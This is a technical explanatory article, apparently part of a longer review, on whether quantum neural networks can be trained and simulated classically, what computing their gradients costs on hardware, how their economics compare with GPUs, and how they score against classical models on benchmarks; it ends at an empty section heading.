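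Rotations about all axes of n separate qubits give an algebra of dimension 3n. General entangling gates raise the dimension to 4ⁿ − 1, one for each Pauli operator except the identity. For 50 qubits that is about 10³⁰. On average, a deep random circuit with this full algebra is equally likely to turn the original measurement into any of these operators. For a noiseless state, the squared averages of all these operators add up to 2ⁿ − 1. The mean square of the output is therefore (2ⁿ − 1)/(4ⁿ − 1), or 1/(2ⁿ + 1), so the plateau is about as flat as McClean and colleagues found.

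A circuit with a smaller algebra spreads the signal over fewer directions. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, credits Fontana, Larocca and their colleagues with the general rule that the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to the algebra's dimension. The rule holds if the measured quantity belongs to the algebra and the input state has enough of its signal there too. With an algebra of dimension n², the variance for 50 qubits is on the order of 1/2,500, and a few thousand shots can be enough to measure the slope. Designers can keep the algebra small by restricting the gates, for example by building in a symmetry of the problem.

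### Poor local minima

A landscape with clear slopes can still lead the optimizer to a poor solution. For example, a circuit with two qubits can have a single adjustable angle t. Rotating the first qubit by t twice gives an average of cos 2t. Rotating the second by t once, after a fixed quarter turn backwards, gives cos(t − π/2), which is sin t. If the cost is cos 2t + ½ sin t, it has one valley at t = −π/2, where the cost is −1.5, and a worse one at t = π/2, where the cost is −0.5. About 46% of random starting angles lead the optimizer to the worse valley.

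If we add up the costs of 50 copies of this circuit, each with its own angle, the slopes stay easy to measure, but the chance that all 50 angles end in the better valley is about one in 24 trillion. A programmer could search each angle separately here, but that no longer works in general once entangling gates make the best value of each angle depend on the others.

Anschuetz and Kiani (2022) drew attention to this problem with a paper subtitled "Quantum variational algorithms are swamped with traps". The problem is separate from barren plateaus, and extra shots don't solve it. On a plateau, enough shots would reveal the way down, but at the bottom of a poor valley the slope is exactly zero and every small step raises the cost.

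### Trainable circuits that a classical computer can follow

Researchers have found many designs without barren plateaus. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue that the structure keeping the slopes large in these designs usually also lets a classical computer calculate the loss function.

The argument works backwards from the measurement. Measuring a qubit after the circuit is equivalent to making a more complicated measurement before it, which can be written as a weighted list of Pauli operators. A general circuit on n qubits can turn a single operator into a list of about 4ⁿ. The squares of the weights always add up to the same total, so in a list that long each weight is tiny and the contributions mostly cancel, which produces a plateau. If the circuit's structure keeps the list short, the weights can stay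 large, and so can the slopes. But an ordinary computer can also store a short list and recalculate the weights whenever the angles change.

The simplest case is a circuit with L layers of gates between neighbouring qubits, followed by a measurement of one qubit. Each layer lets the result depend on at most two more qubits, so the result depends on at most 2L. With 1,000 qubits and 10 layers, that is at most 20 qubits, which take about a million amplitudes to describe. A laptop can compute the same result without simulating the other gates. Measuring all 1,000 qubits together would remove this shortcut, but it would also bring back the barren plateau.

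Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven such designs and found a classical method for every one. These five show how the methods vary:

| Design | Operators that carry the signal | Classical method | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few layers, local measurement | Those on a few neighbouring qubits | Drop the gates that can't affect the result | All angles |
| Gates that treat all qubits alike | Those that treat all qubits alike (23,426 for 50 qubits) | Calculate within this set | All angles |
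| Small Lie algebra | Those in the algebra | Calculate within the algebra | All angles |
| Quantum convolutional network | Mostly those on a few qubits | Drop operators on many qubits | Most random angles |
| Starting angles near zero | A polynomial number | Drop small terms, or use a compressed description | Most angles near the start |

The classical computer also needs the average of each listed operator in the input state. It can calculate these averages if the input is simple enough, such as when each feature of an image rotates one qubit. If the input is a complicated quantum state, a quantum device has to measure the averages once, before training. In either case, the adjustable circuit never has to run on quantum hardware.

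This is a pattern across known designs, and Cerezo and colleagues don't claim it holds for every trainable circuit. The pattern is weaker for five of the eleven designs, including the last two in the table, because the classical method works only for most random angles in those designs. Angles that solve a problem are not typical, so training could move the circuit to a region where the classical calculation is wrong.

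### Quantum convolutional networks

Quantum convolutional networks are a good test of that worry because researchers widely regarded them as one of the most promising designs. Classical convolutional networks, long the standard for recognizing images, alternate between detecting local patterns and shrinking the image. The quantum version alternates layers of gates between neighbouring qubits with pooling layers that discard or measure half of the qubits, so a network of 1,024 qubits is reduced to one in ten rounds. *Absence of Barren Plateaus in Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) proved that these networks have usable slopes, and they did well in many small classification experiments.

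In *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable*, Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024) traced the final measurement back to the input. They found that, at random starting angles, an operator's average contribution falls exponentially with the number of qubits it acts on. At first, the network therefore relies almost entirely on measurements of a few input qubits at a time. For 1,024 qubits, about 4.7 million of the 4¹⁰²⁴ Pauli operators act on only one or two qubits, few enough for a classical computer to store easily.

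This result covers only the start of training, so Bermejo and colleagues also trained a classical replacement from start to finish. They measured each input state along randomly chosen axes, a technique called classical shadows, which lets a computer estimate the averages of many few-qubit operators from one dataset. A classical program then simulated the network and adjusted its angles. The program matched or beat the standard quantum networks on every benchmark dataset they tried, at sizes up to 1,024 qubits.

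How well the classical program can replace the quantum network depends partly on the dataset. In the usual benchmarks, measuring a few qubits at a time is enough to tell the classes apart, so neither the network nor its replacement needs the more complicated operators. A harder dataset might push the network into a region that the classical program can't simulate. Bermejo and colleagues know how to build such datasets by hiding a code-breaking problem inside them, but they consider these mathematical artifacts with little relation to practical problems. They challenge other researchers to find a realistic example, and see no reason to expect the networks to be useful until somebody does. They think training on classical data probably doesn't require a quantum computer.

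Making the network deeper doesn't obviously help. Li and colleagues studied a tree-shaped circuit modelled on these networks, but with the number of layers proportional to the number of qubits rather than to its logarithm. The circuit's output still varied, but the slopes for gates in the middle of the circuit vanished because those gates' effects ended up in qubits that the measurement didn't reach.

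### Possible ways out

Cerezo and colleagues constructed an exception. Their circuit has no barren plateau, and no efficient classical program can reproduce its loss function if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. It achieves this by using the methods of textbook quantum algorithms, which move exponentially large states in an orderly way rather than at random. But Cerezo and colleagues call the construction highly contrived, and it is unclear how to use the same approach in a network that learns from everyday data, because textbook algorithms exist only for very specific tasks.

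Good starting angles, or warm starts, are a more practical hope. In the 50-qubit product above, an optimizer that starts inside the gorge can easily find the bottom, but starting there requires something like the solution to a similar or smaller problem. Cerezo and colleagues note that a classical computer can also reproduce the small patches around good solutions where researchers have proved that usable slopes exist. The computer first needs data from running the circuit on a quantum device, which takes more quantum work than measuring the inputs.

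Other warm starts have only numerical evidence. ADAPT-VQE, a chemistry method that starts close to a circuit that does nothing, has shown large slopes, but nobody has proved that they persist. Majorana propagation, a classical technique, can simulate its circuits efficiently in the cases tested, but there is no guarantee that it can do so throughout training. A warm start could therefore lead to a region that is both trainable and hard to simulate classically, but there is no established example.

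A classical method can be efficient in theory but too slow in practice. If its running time grows as the tenth power of the number of qubits, for example, a quantum computer might be usefully faster, depending on the speed of its hardware. A quantum device is also useful for making the initial measurements, since a classical computer may be unable to calculate the same averages. This use matters mainly for data that starts out quantum.

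The argument does not apply to quantum Boltzmann machines, which learn with quantum states in thermal equilibrium, because they use a different type of cost function. Preparing those states is probably hard for classical computers. Cerezo and colleagues suggest that the machines could combine trainability with a quantum advantage, but this has not yet been shown.

Two recent proposals claim to make general-purpose circuits trainable while keeping them hard to simulate on classical computers. *Taming Barren Plateaus in Arbitrary Parameterized Quantum Circuits without Sacrificing Expressibility* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of small gadgets to an existing circuit. Each gadget lets one qubit interact with a fresh spare qubit through three gates with adjustable angles, and the circuit then discards the spare. When all three angles are zero, the gadget does nothing, so the modified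 circuit can still do everything the original could.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for a Pauli measurement that can depend on at most K qubits at the gadget layer, the variance of the output is at least (τ/4)ᴷ, where τ depends on how the circuit prepares the spare qubits and is at most 1/3. If τ is 1/3 and K is 4, the variance is at least 1/20,736, no matter how many qubits the circuit has. Gates after the gadgets have usable slopes under similar conditions. Gates before the gadgets keep at least a reasonable fraction of the slope they had without them, but that slope may be exponentially small. Adding more gadgets can give a chosen gate a usable slope. They checked the variances for circuits of up to 100 qubits and 2,400 layers, using an efficient classical method to estimate them.

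Chen and colleagues also prove that simulating the modified circuit is at least as hard as simulating the original. This guarantee is weaker than it appears, because a classical program can usually predict the output of a circuit on a plateau by giving its average. The lower bound on the variance also holds for any input state, even pure noise, so the guaranteed signal can come entirely from the spare qubits and the last few gates, which a classical computer can handle. Special settings might use the deep part of the circuit in a way that is hard to simulate, but large slopes at random settings don't show that training will find them. Chen and colleagues note that, with a constant rate of noise, a classical computer can predict the output at most settings.

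Kerenidis, who is affiliated with the company Quantum Signals, separates the quantity used for training from the output that is supposed to be hard to simulate. His n-qubit circuit keeps the number of qubits in state 1 fixed at k, which limits the dimension of the Lie algebra to n². The training cost depends on how pairs of qubits behave together, and he proves that the variance of its slopes scales as k³/n⁵ as long as k stays well below n/2. With 256 qubits and k = 100, the variance is about 10⁻⁶, apart from a constant factor, so estimating a slope takes on the order of a million shots, which is slow but possible.

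The supposed advantage comes after training, when the circuit generates strings of bits. The best known classical method takes about 2^(k/2) operations per string, or about 10¹⁵ when k = 100. At k = 120, a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would produce less than one string per second. A better method could lower these figures. Kerenidis has a stronger hardness argument for typical circuits only when k grows in proportion to n. For smaller k, he can show that some settings are hard, but only conjectures that typical ones are.

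However, a classical computer can efficiently estimate the pair statistics for every k, so training on them doesn't need a quantum computer. Exponentially many distributions over bit strings also share the same pair statistics, so a cost function that depends only on these statistics has the same value for a useful distribution and a useless one with matching pairs. The circuit only partly avoids the dilemma, because the guarantee of usable slopes doesn't cover the aspects of the output that are hard to simulate. Kerenidis does allow for training on other cost functions with the quantum device in the loop.

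Related circuits have run on quantum hardware with up to 32 qubits, which is small enough to simulate, but the version with k = 100 needs at least 216 qubits. Kerenidis leaves open whether the hard distributions are useful for real tasks and argues that only running such models on real data and hardware can answer that question.

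## How long training would take on quantum hardware

Even if a large quantum neural network has usable gradients and no classical substitute, its training time still depends on how many circuits the device must run for each update and how quickly it runs them.

### The cost of one gradient

A gradient is the list of slopes of the cost, one for each adjustable angle. The parameter-shift rule, which appeared in the one-qubit example, gets each slope from two extra averages. It works because an output can depend on a single angle in only one way. As with an input that the circuit encodes once, the average output is a constant plus a single wave:

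f(t) = A + B cos t + C sin t.

A, B and C depend on the input and on all the other angles, but not on t. Raising t by π/2 turns cos t into −sin t and sin t into cos t, and lowering it by π/2 does the same with the signs reversed. Therefore

½[f(t + π/2) − f(t − π/2)] = −B sin t + C cos t,

which is exactly the slope. In the one-qubit network, A = 0, B = cos x and C = −sin x, which gives the slope found earlier.

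The large shift also reduces noise. With 1,000 shots, each average has a typical error of up to about 0.03, and halving the difference between two averages gives a slope with an error of about 0.02. The textbook alternative compares two settings that are close together, for example 0.1 apart, and divides the difference by 0.1. With the same number of shots, this gives a slope with an error of about 0.45.

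Mitarai and colleagues proposed the rule for gates built from Pauli operators. In *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (2018), Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues extended it to every gate whose generator has only two distinct eigenvalues, and gave a method with one extra qubit for the rest. They also point out that an angle that controls several gates needs a separate shift for each gate. For example, suppose t sets two successive rotations and the output is cos 2t, so the derivative is −2 sin 2t. Shifting both rotations together gives ½[cos(2t + π) − cos(2t − π)], which is always 0. Shifting them one at a time and adding the results gives the correct derivative, but takes four circuits instead of two. Classical image networks stay small by using the same weights in many places, but reusing angles in a quantum network doesn't reduce the number of circuits this rule needs.

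With 1,000 shots per circuit and one microsecond per shot, each slope takes two milliseconds. Computing one gradient on one training example therefore takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, for a million parameters and about 63 years for 10¹² parameters. Ten thousand updates of the million-parameter network, using one example per update, would take about 230 days. Sun and colleagues already call the computation prohibitive when a circuit has thousands of parameters.

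The circuits don't depend on each other, so a laboratory could split them among many devices. A thousand quantum computers would cut the 33 minutes to two seconds and the 63 years to 23 days. They would use the same total machine time, so this helps only if quantum computers become cheap.

One microsecond per shot is also an underestimate, because a circuit with more gates takes longer to run. A million one-qubit gates on 100 qubits need at least 10,000 layers. If each layer takes 555 nanoseconds, the typical time for a two-qubit gate on an IBM machine a few years ago, one shot takes about 5.6 milliseconds and the gradient takes about 128 days. Doubling the number of parameters doubles both the number of circuits and the length of each one, so total time grows as the square of the number of parameters.

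### Why backpropagation is so much cheaper

Classical networks avoid computing each weight's slope, the rate at which the output changes with that weight, separately by reusing work. In a chain of 1,000 simple functions with one weight each, the 499th and 500th weights both affect the output through functions 501 to 1,000, so their slopes share almost all their factors. Backpropagation stores the intermediate values while computing the output, then works backwards through the chain, keeping a running product that gives every slope in one pass. Computing the whole gradient takes two or three times as much work as computing the output once, however many weights the network has.

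A quantum computer can't store the intermediate values that backpropagation uses. Measuring the qubits halfway through the circuit disturbs the state that the remaining gates act on, and an unknown state cannot be copied. A simulator can store these values because it keeps the amplitudes as ordinary numbers in memory. Researchers who train small quantum networks in simulation can therefore use backpropagation, so their training times are little help in estimating how long the same job would take on a quantum device.

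*On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (Abbas, King and colleagues, 2023) sets a precise standard for matching the efficiency of classical backpropagation. A method has backpropagation scaling if computing the gradient takes more time and memory than computing the output by a factor that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of parameters. For a 100-qubit machine with a favourable gate time of 10 microseconds, the paper estimates that the parameter-shift rule would take up to a day to compute one gradient for fewer than 10,000 parameters. With backpropagation scaling, it would take on the order of ten seconds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither estimate includes the repeated shots needed for high precision.

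The popular optimizer SPSA nudges every angle up or down at random and compares just two circuits, however many angles there are. But the difference between those circuits mixes the effects of all the angles, so the number of shots needed to estimate each slope to a given precision again rises in proportion to M, as Abbas and colleagues show. A more sophisticated quantum method reduces the total running time from M² to about M^1.5. For a million parameters, this is a thousandfold reduction, but training still takes a thousand times longer than it would with linear scaling.

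### When the gap can close

Abbas and colleagues prove that backpropagation scaling is impossible in general for data consisting of unknown quantum states if the device measures one copy of the state at a time. Their proof uses a circuit with one gate for each of the roughly 4ⁿ Pauli operators on n qubits, with every angle at zero. The slopes are then the averages of those operators in the unknown state, up to a constant. Earlier work showed that estimating them all within ε takes at least about 2ⁿ/ε² copies. With backpropagation scaling, the number of copies would grow only in proportion to n, since the logarithm of 4ⁿ is proportional to n.

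This proof doesn't cover networks that start from a known state, as they do when the data are text or images. For that case, Abbas and colleagues report only that no known method achieves backpropagation's scaling in general, so a better one might exist. They also rule out randomness as the cause. A Markov chain with adjustable probabilities at each step is a classical process that moves between states at random, yet its gradient scales like backpropagation because a computer can record each state without disturbing it.

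Training could be faster if the device can hold many copies of the input state and measure them together. Abbas and colleagues give an algorithm that uses about n(log M)²/ε⁴ copies and a number of quantum operations that grows almost linearly with M. It makes gentle measurements, which barely disturb the copies, and compares the results with a classical description of the state, which it updates as it goes. That description has up to 2ⁿ entries, so the classical work grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Reducing the error ε tenfold also takes ten thousand times as many copies.

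For 20 to 40 qubits, the description might still fit in a classical computer. Abbas and colleagues suggest the method could be worthwhile at that size if the quantum states come from nature and are scarce. The method doesn't help with a network that is valuable because it is too large to simulate. Removing the exponential scaling in general would also solve an open problem in quantum information, which is how to efficiently predict the results of many measurements from few copies of a state.

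Restricting the circuit works better. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) identifies circuits that reach the standard because their adjustable gates commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. These gates follow an arbitrary preparation step, and each can be treated as the last one before the measurement. If the gates and the measured quantity are Pauli operators, one set of shots gives all the slopes. These circuits are less flexible, however, because commuting gates produce no new directions when they combine. Adding more of them therefore widens the circuit's range far more slowly than adding general gates would.

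*Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (Mathur, Barkoutsos and colleagues, 2026) uses commuting gates one layer at a time. Its "butterfly" circuit has about log n layers for n qubits, and the gates in each layer commute because they act on separate pairs of qubits. A fixed number of circuits gives the slopes for a whole layer, so the number of circuits per update grows as log n. Mathur and colleagues first train two half-size circuits and freeze them, then train only the layer that joins them. They acknowledge that this can miss the best overall settings, but it keeps the work on the device small.

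With this method, they trained a network to fill in missing values in hospital records, using a 16-qubit circuit on a trapped-ion machine made by IonQ, where three of them work. A 16-qubit butterfly has eight gates in its joining layer. They report no loss of performance compared with simulation. At 32 qubits, they trained in simulation and used the hardware only to run the finished network. The 16-qubit result is evidence that training on a device can work, though a laptop could do the same job at that size.

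Kerenidis extends the approach to a planned circuit with 1,024 qubits and about 15,000 parameters. Each training update needs about 4,000 different circuits, well below one per parameter. He counts circuits rather than shots because the control system has to compile and upload each circuit separately, but the shots also take time. If his k³/n⁵ rule for the variance of the slopes holds for this layout with k = 100, a typical slope is so small that each circuit needs about 1.1 billion shots. At one microsecond per shot, one update would take about 52 days.

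*Quantum Neural Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (2025) attributes the M² scaling to the usual practice of giving each parameter its own layer, rather than to a basic feature of quantum networks. If the parameters instead shape a fixed number of control signals over a fixed time, adding a parameter doesn't have to lengthen the circuit. This is a fair point, and such a design may be enough for some problems, but it works only when a few smoothly varying signals are sufficient.

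*Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a different shortcut, training a small classical network to guess the gradient instead of measuring it. This was about 7,900 times faster than the parameter-shift rule at 20 qubits, but only 3% to 22% faster than backpropagation on the same graphics processor. The tests covered circuits of 2 to 20 qubits, which are small enough for a simulator to supply everything the network needs to learn from. It is unclear whether such a network could be trained for a circuit too large to simulate.

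### Comparing the machines

Even with an efficient way to compute gradients, a quantum computer has to compete with very fast classical hardware. *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) defines a quantum economic advantage as solving a problem faster than any classical computer that costs the same. To achieve this, the quantum computer must have enough qubits to run the problem, and its algorithm must save enough steps to make up for how slowly it performs each one.

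If a classical algorithm takes f(n) steps on a problem of size n, a quantum algorithm takes g(n), and each quantum step takes as long as C classical steps, the two take the same time when f(n) = C × g(n). Choi and colleagues take C to be a million, multiplying a factor of 10,000 for slower raw speed by 100 for the extra gates that error correction requires. The standard example is Grover's algorithm, which finds an item in an unsorted list of N entries in about √N steps, where a classical search takes about N. With C at a million, the two take the same time when N = 10⁶√N, or N = 10¹², and Grover's algorithm is faster on longer lists. This threshold is 10⁸ for a more optimistic C of 10⁴ and 10¹⁶ for a pessimistic C of 10⁸.

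Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, apply this framework to AI and put the slowdown at 10¹³. Thompson is an author of both papers. Their estimate multiplies three factors:

- 10³ because a superconducting gate takes that much longer than a classical arithmetic operation;
- 10² for error correction;
- 10⁸ because a dollar buys that much more parallel work on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI systems.

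The underlying prices give the same result. IBM charged $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit processor. At two million gates a second and 100 physical gates for each corrected one, a dollar buys about 10⁴ corrected operations, or about 10⁵ if all the qubits work at once. An Nvidia H100 GPU cost $2 to $4 an hour and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations, 10¹³ times the higher quantum figure.

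Most of the difference from the earlier estimate comes from comparing with GPUs instead of an ordinary processor. Choi and colleagues also calculated a ratio of 10⁸ for parallel work per dollar with error correction. The GPU delivers about 10⁴ times as many operations per dollar as their processor, and the smaller quantum chip widens the gap by another factor of ten.

The 33-minute gradient for a million parameters would cost $3,200 at $1.60 a second. A classical network with a million weights needs about six million operations to compute a gradient on one example, which costs less than a billionth of a cent. The study of effective dimension suggested that a quantum parameter may do more than a classical weight, but it would have to do vastly more to make up for the difference in cost.

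### Search, matrix multiplication and attention

With a slowdown of 10¹³, Grover's algorithm breaks even when 10¹³√N = N, or N = 10²⁶. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed the main places where deep learning might use a faster quantum subroutine. The break-even points below follow from their formulas but omit constants and the overhead of precision.

| Task | Classical steps | Quantum steps | Crossing point | Size for comparison |
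|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search N options | N | √N | 10²⁶ options | Several hundred settings in the largest hyperparameter search they know of |
| Multiply two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ rows | About 16,000 in a large language model |
| Attention over N tokens, with k important entries per token | N² | N^1.5 × √k | 10²⁶ × k tokens | About 10¹³ tokens in a whole training dataset |
| Cluster N data points | N | log N | About 5 × 10¹⁴ points | About 10¹³ tokens in a whole training dataset |

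A hyperparameter search tries different training settings, such as how large each update should be. Gundlach and colleagues put the crossing point for this use at 10²⁴. For choosing actions in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, they put it at more than 10²⁰. The largest known search had a few hundred options, far below either figure. Grover's algorithm also fails if the same setting gives a different score on each try, and training usually involves some randomness.

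One could instead search over the weights. A network with 87 weights that are each either 0 or 1 has more than 10²⁶ possible settings, enough to reach the crossing point, but the search would take too long. At 20,000 corrected operations a second, the 10¹³ steps needed at the crossing point would take about 16 years. In one month, the limit that Gundlach and colleagues set for such a subroutine, the machine could search the settings of only about 71 weights, even if it could test each setting in a single step. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and gradient descent finds good values without trying every combination.

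Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training and running modern neural networks. For N × N matrices, the quantum method reduces the number of steps by a factor of N, but with 16,000 rows it is still about 600 million times worse per dollar than classical hardware. It can't do much better than N² steps, because the computer has to write out all N² numbers in the answer.

In the attention step, a language model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other token in the text. The quantum algorithm speeds this up by at most a factor of about √(N/k), where N is the number of tokens and k is the number of important entries for each token. For a million tokens with 100 important entries each, that is a hundredfold speedup, compared with a slowdown by a factor of 10¹³.

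Clustering, which developers use to remove duplicates and choose training data, looks much more promising because the number of steps in the quantum algorithm grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Datasets would have to grow about fiftyfold before the quantum algorithm became faster than the classical one, and they have been more than doubling every year. But the speed-up requires data that fall into clear clusters. It also requires quantum random access memory (QRAM), which HHL and similar algorithms assume but nobody has built at a useful size. Even then, it would shorten only data preparation, not training itself.

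Gundlach and colleagues conclude that quantum computers need a breakthrough to have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two. They are less confident that this applies to quantum neural networks. Most of these networks have no formula for how long training takes, so no one can calculate the point at which quantum computers would train them faster than classical computers train their counterparts.

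### How wrong the estimate could be

A quantum gate is not equivalent to a floating-point operation, the unit of arithmetic in the GPU figure. Choi and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because each algorithm's step count uses its own machine's operations. That is true if the counts are accurate, but both papers set the unknown constants to 1. A GPU can multiply two 16-bit numbers in one operation, while a quantum computer needs hundreds of gates, so the real gap for ordinary arithmetic is probably wider than 10¹³.

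Quantum hardware can still be faster for simulating quantum systems. Each gate on 50 qubits can change all 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, so a direct classical simulation needs about 10¹⁵ operations per gate, which outweighs a quantum slowdown of 10¹³. An overhead this large can therefore rule out Grover's algorithm without ruling out quantum computing. A quantum neural network could also be worth using, but only if it depends on circuits that classical computers have no shortcut for simulating.

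The price is a weak point in the estimate because it comes from cloud access to a small, noisy machine in a young market, and it could fall a lot. Choi and colleagues used the same $1.60 for a chip with 127 qubits, which gives almost five times as much parallel work for the money. But the calculation also favors the quantum computer by treating all 27 qubits as if they were already error-corrected. A logical qubit, one reliable qubit made from many error-prone ones, takes far more than 27 physical qubits. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 4,000 per logical qubit when one gate operation in a thousand fails and the target is one failure in 10¹⁸. Cutting the gate error rate tenfold would reduce that to about 900. Gundlach and colleagues also note that Toffoli gates, the three-qubit gates often used to measure quantum algorithms, run 10 to 100 times more slowly than two-qubit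 gates.

The GPU advantage applies only to work that can run in parallel. When each step has to wait for the last, quantum hardware would be slower by a factor of 10⁵, and an algorithm with a quadratic speedup would break even at 10¹⁰ classical steps. Little of deep learning is this sequential, because developers favour architectures that keep thousands of processors busy at once.

Other hardware could change these figures, but not clearly for the better. Gundlach and colleagues found that an IonQ trapped-ion machine took about half a millisecond per two-qubit gate, and was roughly a thousand times slower and a thousand times more expensive than superconducting systems. Neutral-atom computers, which hold atoms in place with laser light, cost about a tenth as much per second, but few suppliers publish their gate times. Photonic computers, which use light, might be faster, but there were too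 few data to judge. Even if one of these machines reduced the slowdown a thousandfold, matrix multiplication would break even only at 10¹⁰ rows.

Gundlach and colleagues tested their forecasts by varying the growth rates of the hardware and multiplying the running times by factors from 10⁻³ to 10⁴. Dense matrix multiplication stayed out of reach until after 2050 in almost every case. Only much faster improvement in gate speed made a real difference; extra qubits had little effect because time was the tighter limit. For Grover's algorithm, assumptions less favourable to quantum computers delayed the advantage considerably, but more favourable ones barely brought it forward. The researchers attribute this to the one-month limit, but changing that limit didn't move the forecasts, which seems inconsistent with their explanation.

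Their forecasts also assume that GPUs keep improving. Some of the work they cite suggests that GPU progress might stall in the 2030s, which would give quantum computers longer to catch up. A working fault-tolerant machine might also lead to better algorithms, since researchers could then test their ideas at scale.

### The machines available now

The physicist John Preskill surveyed quantum hardware in a December 2025 keynote, published by Quantum Frontiers as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). Superconducting processors from IBM and Google had more than 100 qubits, with error rates approaching one in a thousand per two-qubit gate. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine had lower error rates and more connections between its qubits, but ion traps run orders of magnitude more slowly. Neutral-atom machines had reached thousands of physical qubits, but with higher error rates.

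Hardware speed limits how many shots a researcher can run during training. One round of error checking takes about a millisecond in a neutral-atom array, compared with about a microsecond on some solid-state chips. At a millisecond per shot, the 33-minute gradient would take 23 days. However, atoms and ions can move, which allows extra connections between them. Preskill expects these connections to make error correction more efficient, which would recover part of the lost time.

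Current quantum computers can run circuits with thousands of two-qubit gates, while many scientific and commercial applications need billions or trillions. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a circuit of 5,000 gates runs without any error less than 1% of the time. Researchers can correct for some of these errors statistically, but not in a million-gate circuit, where the chance of an error-free run is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A million-parameter network in which every parameter has its own gate would therefore need full error correction. With the 100-fold overhead used in both estimates, computing the gradient would take about 35 years, compared with 128 days on uncorrected qubits.

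Researchers have now demonstrated error correction in the laboratory. Gundlach and colleagues cite a recent Google experiment in which the error rate of superconducting qubits fell below the threshold where adding more qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable. The estimated hardware requirements of some algorithms are also falling. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a widely used form of encryption from 20 million to less than one million, mostly by using qubits more efficiently.

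Forecasts of quantum hardware have a poor record, though. In 2023, Choi and colleagues extrapolated IBM's growth in qubit numbers and predicted about 40,000 physical qubits by 2026 or 2027, enough for 40 logical qubits, and 1,000 logical qubits in 2038. The IBM processors that Quantum Frontiers described at the end of 2025 had more than 100 physical qubits. Developers had concentrated on improving the qubits, which the count doesn't measure, but a large trained network needs both more qubits and better ones. Preskill expects dramatic progress towards scalable error correction within five years, but gives no number.

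### IBM's claims of quantum advantage

The strongest recent evidence that quantum computers can already beat classical ones comes from simulating matter. In July 2026, IBM and the software company Algorithmiq announced that one of IBM's Heron processors had simulated how information moves through a material whose properties vary from place to place, as they do in real catalysts and battery electrolytes (IBM, 2026). The team chose settings that the processor could handle but that were difficult to simulate with the leading classical methods.

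Checking the answer was hard because the classical methods gave different answers. The researchers changed the noise in the circuits, adjusted the gates and repeated the work on several IBM processors. The results stayed stable, which is evidence that they didn't come from the faults of one device, but it isn't an independent check against the right answer. IBM and Algorithmiq had posted the problem on a public tracker eight months earlier, and they report that no classical method had reliably solved it across the full range of settings by the time of the announcement.

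According to *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026), the scientists reported three experiments in which quantum computers outpaced classical machines on useful computations, and invited others to prove them wrong. Algorithmiq released some of its own classical software so that others could test such claims. This is IBM's account of its own machine, and a claim like this holds only until somebody finds a better classical method. Preskill had warned that classical methods for chemistry and materials were improving quickly, mainly through better algorithms, and that AI might improve them further.

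If the material simulation holds up, it will show that a noisy processor can do a scientific calculation better than the available classical methods, but it won't shorten the training times above. In a simulation, the physics of the material determines the gates, so researchers can run the circuit and average the shots without computing a gradient. A quantum neural network starts with unknown angles and needs thousands of such averages for every update.

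## How quantum neural networks score against classical models

Slow, expensive hardware might still be worth using if quantum neural networks made better predictions than classical models trained on the same data. Researchers can test this on a small scale by simulating the networks, and the published results look encouraging. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) collected 55 papers on quantum machine learning with "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't. Other search terms, such as "better than" and "benchmark", gave similar results. The three researchers, who work at the quantum computing company Xanadu, then ran their own comparison to check these findings.

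### A test on 160 datasets

To avoid choosing models to suit a conclusion, Bowles and colleagues started with about 3,500 papers, kept those with at least 30 citations, and narrowed these to 29 that proposed a quantum classifier for ordinary data. They drew 15 at random, dropped four they couldn't reasonably implement, and built 12 models from the rest. Seven were quantum neural networks, three used quantum circuits to compute kernels or features, and two were quantum convolutional networks.

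Every task was to sort inputs into two classes. Some data were very simple, such as points on either side of a flat boundary, or noisy images of bars and stripes. Harder tasks included shrunken handwritten digits and pairs of curves winding through a high-dimensional space. Varying the difficulty or the number of input features (usually 2 to 20) gave 160 datasets. The simulations used up to 18 qubits and did not include hardware noise.

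Changing settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers could take the same model from almost random guessing to near-perfect accuracy. Bowles and colleagues therefore tried every combination of settings on a grid, for every model and dataset. They scored each combination with five-fold cross-validation, which trains the model on four fifths of the training data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has been the test set. One quantum kernel had 108 combinations, so they trained it 540 times per dataset.

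The classical models were a simple neural network, a support vector machine (a standard kernel method) and a small convolutional network. All were off-the-shelf and well short of the state of the art, yet each ranked first overall in its family. The strongest quantum model was a hybrid with a quantum circuit between two small classical networks. It came first on three of the seven benchmarks for neural networks, and the purely classical network came first on the other four.

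The quantum models didn't catch up as the problems got harder. Nearly all of them did badly on the flat boundary, where the classical models were almost perfect, and they got worse as the number of features grew. This is likely because their wave-like outputs tend to produce repeating boundaries, and these data need a straight one. The winding curves were built from Fourier series, so they might have been expected to suit models with wave-like outputs. But the quantum models struggled on the hardest versions, while the classical models stayed above 90%.

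### Removing the entanglement

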